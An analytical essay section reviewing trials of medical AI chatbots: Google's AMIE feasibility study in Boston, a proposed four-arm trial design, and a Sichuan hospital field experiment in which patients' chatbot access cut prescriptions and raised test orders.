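The study of Google's AMIE, published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, describes both changes in more detail. The March version is titled *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Like PreA, AMIE informed the patient and briefed the doctor, who got a summary with the transcript. Of 114 patients who started at a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointment.

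The researchers interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients. They said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking what they had read. They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. They also said that patients arrived with better-organised thoughts and questions than people who had searched the web.

Some doctors found the summaries inconvenient. They arrived outside normal preparation time, so the doctors had to review the same patient more than once.

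The researchers also interviewed twenty patients. They liked the detailed questions and plain language, and said that AMIE helped them organise their thoughts before a short appointment. Because too many people dropped out, the researchers moved later interviews to straight after the chat, so some patients could not yet say how the appointment had gone. In the surveys, fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

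Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but in 16 of those they had no chance to read AMIE's output. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that AMIE helped the doctor prepare in 33 of the other 44. That is 75% of the visits where the doctor could read the output and returned a survey, but only a third of all visits. In more than half of the 44, doctors thought AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did. Doctors who ignored the summary or found it useless may have been less likely to fill in a survey.

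According to Hits Radio, a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing a possible cancer. The interviewed clinicians, however, thought that AMIE had reduced patients' anxiety.

The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes further than a study without a control group allows. The doctor who supervised each chat also spoke with the patient afterwards to answer concerns and correct mistakes. Patients had therefore already talked to a doctor before their appointments, which could have prepared them as much as the chatbot did. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that because of this close supervision, the study cannot show how safe AMIE would be without it.

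The nationwide trial that Schaekermann and Chen announced will add a control group, but the two effects will probably be difficult to separate, as they were in the PreA trial.

### A trial with four groups

Researchers could separate the two effects by independently varying what the patient gets and what the specialist gets. Every patient would answer the same history questions, because the chatbot needs the answers to write its report. The chatbot would then explain the possible diagnoses to a random half of the patients and suggest what to ask. In a separate random split, the specialist would get the full report for half the patients and only age and sex for the rest. The table shows invented average consultation lengths, in minutes.

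| | Specialist gets age and sex | Specialist gets the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only asks questions | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot also explains | 4.2 | 3.1 |

In this example, the report saves 1.0 minute when the patient has had no explanation and 1.1 minutes when they have. The explanation saves 0.2 minutes without the report and 0.3 minutes with it. Briefing the doctor would therefore account for most of the benefit. A trial with only the top-left and bottom-right groups, which receive neither or both, would find a saving of 1.3 minutes, about the same as PreA's, but couldn't show how much of it came from the report and how much from the explanation.

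Four groups need not mean a much larger trial, because each comparison uses every patient. With PreA's 2,069 participants, about 1,035 would have a specialist with the report and 1,035 would not. PreA's consultation times had a standard deviation of about 2.5 minutes, so the smallest difference that such a trial could reliably detect is:

2.5 × √(15.7 ÷ 1,035) ≈ 0.31 minutes, or 18 seconds

The same applies to the explanation. Testing whether the two reinforce each other is harder because the smallest detectable difference is twice as large.

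The hospital could send the report to the specialist's computer instead of showing it on the patient's phone. Patients' ratings would then be fairer, because patients would not know whether the doctor had read the report unless the doctor mentioned something from it. When specialists did not get the report, researchers could compare PreA's diagnosis with the specialist's, which PreA would not have influenced. Sorin and Klang argue that urgent symptoms should reach staff before the chat is finished, so the hospital would have to pass these on in all four groups, even when the rest of the report was withheld.

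Sorin and Klang also propose a useful outcome measure. Researchers would first ask each patient, in the same neutral words, what they hoped to discuss, and later check what the chatbot and its summary had missed. In one study they cite, patients and doctors in an emergency department described the main complaint differently in about a third of 6,722 cases. Researchers could also use the patients' answers to check whether the consultation covered what they came for, which consultation length and satisfaction scores don't measure.

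This design would still not show whether answering questions itself helps patients put their story in order, as some of AMIE's users said it did, because all four groups would answer questions. Adding a fifth group that went straight to the specialist would show how much it helps.

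## Chatbot access across a whole hospital: the field experiment in Sichuan

PreA sent the specialist a report. In a field experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, only the patients got anything. They received a link to an LLM chatbot, and their doctors did not know that an experiment was under way, so any effect on the consultation had to come through the patient. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, found that doctors prescribed less and ordered more tests for patients who had the link. In a much smaller survey, these patients were also a little less content with the visit and less willing to follow the doctor's advice. (Chen, an economist at Peking University, is not the Chen who led the review of decision aids for cancer patients.)

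### Half of each doctor's patients

The hospital serves a mostly rural population, and 44% of the patients in the experiment were farmers. As at the PreA hospitals, patients book directly with a specialist. Consultations average about nine minutes.

The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 and randomised both doctors and bookings. The researchers first assigned 117 doctors to an "exposed" group and 62 to an "unexposed" group. Whenever an adult booked online with an exposed doctor, the booking had an even chance of including a link to the chatbot. Patients of unexposed doctors never got the link.

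| Group | Doctor | Link to the chatbot | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of the link among patients of the same doctors. The third, unexposed group is there to detect spillover. A doctor who meets several patients who question the need for antibiotics might start prescribing fewer to everyone. The control patients would then get fewer antibiotics too, and comparing them with the treatment group would understate the chatbot's effect. The unexposed group would reveal this because its patients also had no link and their doctors never met anyone who had one.

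Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the control and unexposed groups on any clinical outcome, and no lasting change in exposed doctors' habits after the experiment ended. But the doctors had very little exposure. Patients used the chatbot before only 998 visits, or 17.1% of those in the treatment group. Exposed doctors averaged eight or nine such visits in a month, out of roughly 150 including patients without an online booking. A doctor who hears about AI from one patient in 17 has little reason to change how they treat the others, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to this level of exposure.

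### One question, one reply

In 81.5% of conversations, the patient sent a single message and got a single reply. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them.

The chatbot usually brought up treatment and tests itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11.4% of their messages and tests in 8.5%, while the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies. The researchers used another LLM, GPT-4o, to assess whether each reply recommended the medicine or test it mentioned and whether it added a caution.

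| What the chatbot mentioned | Recommended, no caution | Recommended with a caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary medicines | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |

The chatbot included cautions in about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 91% of mentions of traditional medicine and 88% of mentions of antibiotics, but only 3% of mentions of tests. Chen and colleagues call this advice "directional", meaning that it pushes patients away from medicines and towards tests. That description fits traditional medicine and antibiotics well, but it fits ordinary medicines less well because the chatbot recommended them in 63% of mentions, usually with a warning.

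The scoring rules also widened the gap a little. A reply that listed tests and their purposes counted as recommending them, but a reply that told patients to ask a doctor whether they needed a medicine did not count as recommending it. Medicines also have more risks to warn about, so a good doctor, too, would say more about the side effects of an antibiotic than about the dangers of a blood count.

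Chen and colleagues think the imbalance comes partly from developers' fear of being sued. A developer may be sued if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. As evidence of this fear, they cite OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for its models, which included protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. The same list includes preventing serious harm to users, which would produce much the same caution. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidelines around five values, including minimising harm. The Sichuan chatbot came from a start-up that had adapted a general-purpose model, which the paper does not name, so one company's guidelines are weak evidence of why this chatbot behaved as it did.

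The researchers also sent patients' opening messages to six well-known LLMs. When the models mentioned tests, all six recommended them without caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%, and Chen and colleagues argue that the models would not differ so much if their answers only reflected the medical evidence. But some of the range is due to phrasing. GPT-4o scored high partly because it often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, which counted as a recommendation.

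Other research suggests that chatbots commonly share the tendency to recommend tests but not the caution about medicines. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025), people trained to play patients with angina or asthma consulted Ernie Bot 3.5, the model used in the Dongguan surgery trial. It requested unnecessary tests in 91.9% of 384 conversations and suggested inappropriate or potentially harmful medicines in 57.8%. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did much the same in smaller samples. Ernie Bot was given the role of a doctor, which probably made it more likely to prescribe. A hospital that offers patients a different chatbot, or gives the same one different instructions, could therefore see a different effect on prescribing.

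### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The main analysis is by intention to treat, so it counts everyone who received the link, including the 83% who ignored it. The confidence intervals here were calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Share of visits with | Average | Change with the link, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 (−5.8 to −3.4) |
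| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 (−3.6 to −0.8) |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.3) |
| A return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (−2.6 to 0.2) |

The changes match the direction of the chatbot's advice, and the first is far too large to be due to chance. Goodwill or expectation is also unlikely to explain them, because the doctors who kept the medical records did not know about the experiment. Some patients came several times and could have the link for one visit but not another. In an analysis of each patient's first visit only, prescribing fell by 3.7 points and testing rose by 3.6, but the drop in antibiotics was no longer significant.

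Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan (roughly one US dollar) per visit. Spending on tests rose by about 6 yuan, but this increase was not statistically significant. The total bill, about 206 yuan, hardly changed, though the data are consistent with anything from a decrease of 15 yuan to an increase of 14.

The link had a larger effect with doctors who said in a later survey that medical knowledge patients pick up elsewhere is "very helpful". With these doctors, it lowered prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9. With the rest, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed. Chen and colleagues infer that doctors were going along with what patients asked for. If doctors had instead ordered tests to protect themselves against patients who seemed likely to complain, testing would probably have risen at least as much among doctors who dislike being questioned.

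Among doctors who strongly believe patients should follow instructions, prescribing still fell by about 3 points, roughly half the drop among the others, so the paper's claim that the effects were largely absent in this group is a little too strong. The doctors gave their opinions after the experiment, so a month of meeting better-prepared patients could have influenced some of their answers.

Between October and December 2025, long after the links had expired, visits by patients from the treatment group were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, while prescribing had returned to normal. The difference in testing is only just significant at the looser 10% level, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive.

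The paper gives the hospital's average visit length but does not compare the groups, although the registry entry, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), lists visit length among the primary outcomes. The team submitted that entry about two weeks before the experiment began. A comparison would have helped to explain PreA's shorter consultations, because in Sichuan the doctor had no report to read.

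### From the offer to the users

The figures for prescribing and testing show the effect of offering the chatbot. Researchers can use them to estimate the chatbot's effect on the people who used it.

Take 1,000 visits in the treatment group. Patients used the chatbot before 171 of them, and 46 fewer visits ended with a prescription than in the control group. If the link made no difference to the 829 visits where nobody used it, all 46 must be among the 171:

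4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

The same division for testing gives 2.7 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 16 points. In the invented gallbladder clinic, 60% of patients accepted the chatbot and the offer raised the average score by nine points, so the division gives 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 points, the chatbot's actual effect on its users.

Randomisation made the two groups comparable, but the offer itself may have affected patients who never used the chatbot. Along with the link, the Sichuan hospital sent the treatment group a separate message encouraging them to use the tool before their visit, and the registry entry describes this group as "prompted to learn about their health conditions". Control patients got only the usual booking confirmation. Some patients may have ignored the link but still been prompted to look up their symptoms elsewhere or think harder about what to ask.

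Even a small effect of this kind matters, because there were nearly five non-users for every user.

| Assumed drop in prescribing among non-users | Implied drop among users |
|---|---|
| None | 27 points |
| 1 point | 22 points |
| 2 points | 17 points |

The figures for traditional medicine suggest that the simple division does overstate the effect. It implies that using the chatbot cut these prescriptions by 13 percentage points, when only 18% of all visits ended with one. The chatbot mentioned traditional medicine in 11% of its replies, and so in at most 14% of its conversations. Its warnings could therefore explain the whole drop only if nearly every patient who read one would otherwise have received such a prescription. The confidence interval runs from about 5 to 21 points, so the true effect may be near the bottom of that range. Users may also have become warier of medicines in general,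 or the hospital's message may have influenced some non-users. Another group that received the encouragement without a chatbot would have helped to separate these explanations.

Whatever its exact size, the effect on users applies only to the kind of people who took up the offer. They were more often young, male, employed and visiting for the first time. The estimate does not show what would happen if all patients, including farmers, used the chatbot.

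The result also depends on whether the control patients were using AI. The researchers chose a hospital where they expected few patients to use it already, since widespread ChatGPT use in the control group would have blurred the comparison. Such a hospital would be harder to find now. 经济观察报's *先问AI再看医生* (2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports an August 2026 survey of 1,333 people in which 92.0% had asked AI about an illness or about getting care, and 69.7% took its advice to the doctor. The survey was run with an online questionnaire company, so it probably overstates use in rural Sichuan, but it is clear enough that AI use is growing.

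### Less satisfied patients, in a survey that few answered

The researchers invited patients to complete a short survey on the day of the visit or the day after, and paid them 2 to 10 yuan for doing so. The survey drew 2,247 responses (a 13% response rate): 640 from patients with the link, 789 from control patients and 818 from patients of unexposed doctors. The table compares the treatment and control groups, and the adjusted figures account for patients' characteristics and which doctor they saw.

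| Share of patients who | Unadjusted difference with the link | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Were "very satisfied" with the visit | about −3 points | −3.2 (−7.1 to 0.7) |
| Found communication "very smooth" | about −2 points | −3.5 (−7.2 to 0.2) |
| Intended to "fully comply" with the doctor's advice | about −5.5 points | −4.1 (−7.8 to −0.4) |

According to the paper's abstract, access to the chatbot reduces satisfaction, but the interval for that effect includes zero. Only the drop in intended compliance is significant at the 5% level, and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three questions. Most patients in every group were satisfied, and about 83% of those with the link were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at the 5% level, the survey would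 have needed around 2,100 responses per group, roughly three times as many as it got.

The difference in response rates is a further worry. The rate was 11.0% in the treatment group and 13.5% in the control group, and chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in ten thousand trials. The link therefore seems to have affected who replied. The missing replies alone probably don't explain the result. At the control group's rate, the treatment group would have sent about 148 more responses, and all of those patients would have needed to be very satisfied to close the gap in satisfaction. But nearly nine in ten patients in both groups did not answer, and the few who did may have been different sorts of people.

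One reason to take the ratings seriously is that goodwill towards a new tool would push them the other way. Such goodwill may have helped to raise the communication ratings in PreA's trial. The Sichuan control patients received an ordinary booking confirmation, so they had no obvious reason to feel let down or to be generous.

Of the chatbot users who answered, 84% rated it very helpful, but satisfaction with the visit was, if anything, lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have raised patients' expectations of how much a doctor would explain. Nine minutes with a busy specialist could easily disappoint someone who has just read a long, patient and personal reply. Doctors may also have been more curt. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in China by Currie and colleagues, in which some people posing as patients showed that they knew about antibiotics. Doctors prescribed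 them fewer antibiotics but treated them less courteously.

Patients with the link were as likely as the others to attend the appointment, buy the medicines the doctor prescribed and complete the tests, so their behaviour gives no sign of a breakdown in trust. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, since people don't always take the medicines they buy. Purchases also wouldn't reveal distrust if a patient had already persuaded the doctor not to prescribe a medicine.

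### What the doctors noticed

Of the 179 doctors surveyed, 171 responded, and their answers were mostly more favourable to the chatbot. Among exposed doctors, 24.8% said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of unexposed doctors. Exposed doctors also more often reported that patients understood their condition very well (22.9% against 19.4%) and that communication was very smooth (36.7% against 30.6%). However, they were 5.7 percentage points less likely to call their patients very compliant.

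Too few doctors were surveyed to conclude from their answers and the patients' that the chatbot made the conversation easier for doctors and worse for patients. The percentages correspond to 109 exposed and 62 unexposed doctors, so the 95% confidence intervals extend about 13 to 15 points either side of each difference, with zero well inside all of them. In a further analysis, doctors with more chatbot users among their patients reported clearer descriptions and lower compliance, but neither result was significant at the 5% level.

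The differences also look too large for the chatbot to have caused. The doctors were describing their patients in general, and chatbot users accounted for about 6% of an exposed doctor's visits, so the effect on those users would have to be very large to change a doctor's overall impression. Chen and colleagues describe the doctors' survey as exploratory.

Doctors seem to have noticed that more patients were using AI. Exposed doctors guessed that 25% of their patients had consulted it beforehand, while unexposed doctors guessed 16%. Doctors could often have learned this from the patients themselves, since 81% of the users who answered the patient survey said they had told the doctor about it.

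### Useful questions, lost trust or noise

The survey results may be partly noise, but the changes in prescribing and testing are not, so the consultations did differ in some way. A patient who questions a prescription might well report being less willing to "fully comply", so a modest drop in compliance is believable even though the survey alone is weak evidence for it. The evidence for lower satisfaction is even weaker.

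Lower compliance could be a good thing if patients were turning down medicines they didn't need. Over-prescribing is well documented in China, and some evidence from the experiment points this way. The link cut prescriptions of traditional medicine by nearly 3 points among doctors who, earlier in the year, had prescribed more of it than was typical for their department, compared with half a point among the others. The pattern for antibiotics was similar. But doctors who prescribe a lot also have more prescriptions that could be cut, including necessary ones, and nobody checked whether the patients who went without these medicines would have benefited from them. The hospital's records include diagnoses, so independent doctors could review a sample of visits and judge which prescriptions and tests were warranted.

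Doctors quoted in the press blame AI advice for both unnecessary tests and missed ones. In *AI问诊渐热 催生医疗新考题* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 经济参考报 on patients who consult AI first, a Beijing ear specialist complains that AI recommends many tests that patients don't need at that point. A paediatrician at another Beijing hospital describes a six-year-old with a history of asthma whose parent had typed "allergy, asthma, cough" into a chatbot. It diagnosed an asthma attack and suggested inhaled medicine. The doctor heard signs of pneumonia and wanted a blood test and a chest X-ray, but the parent refused and took only the medicine home. Two days later the child was back with a fever, rapid breathing and pneumonia. Here the AI's advice led to more medicine and fewer tests, the reverse of the average effect in Sichuan. We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, but it illustrates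 why a fall in compliance could be dangerous even when the average patient is no worse off.

Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, registered a field study for 2026 in which people trained to play patients bring AI's diagnostic suggestions to real doctors. Because the researchers control what each "patient" says, the study may show whether doctors adopt or resist the suggestions, which the Sichuan data can't show directly.

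Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the chatbot did more good than harm. The drop in prescriptions may have spared people useless drugs or denied them helpful ones. The additional tests may have found illnesses that doctors would have missed, or wasted money. Patients who comply less may be avoiding unnecessary treatment or ignoring sound advice. If return visits did fall, people may have stayed away because they were better or because they felt less need to come back. Deciding between these possibilities would take data on patients' health, but the trial's only measure of what happened to them afterwards was whether they returned to the same hospital.
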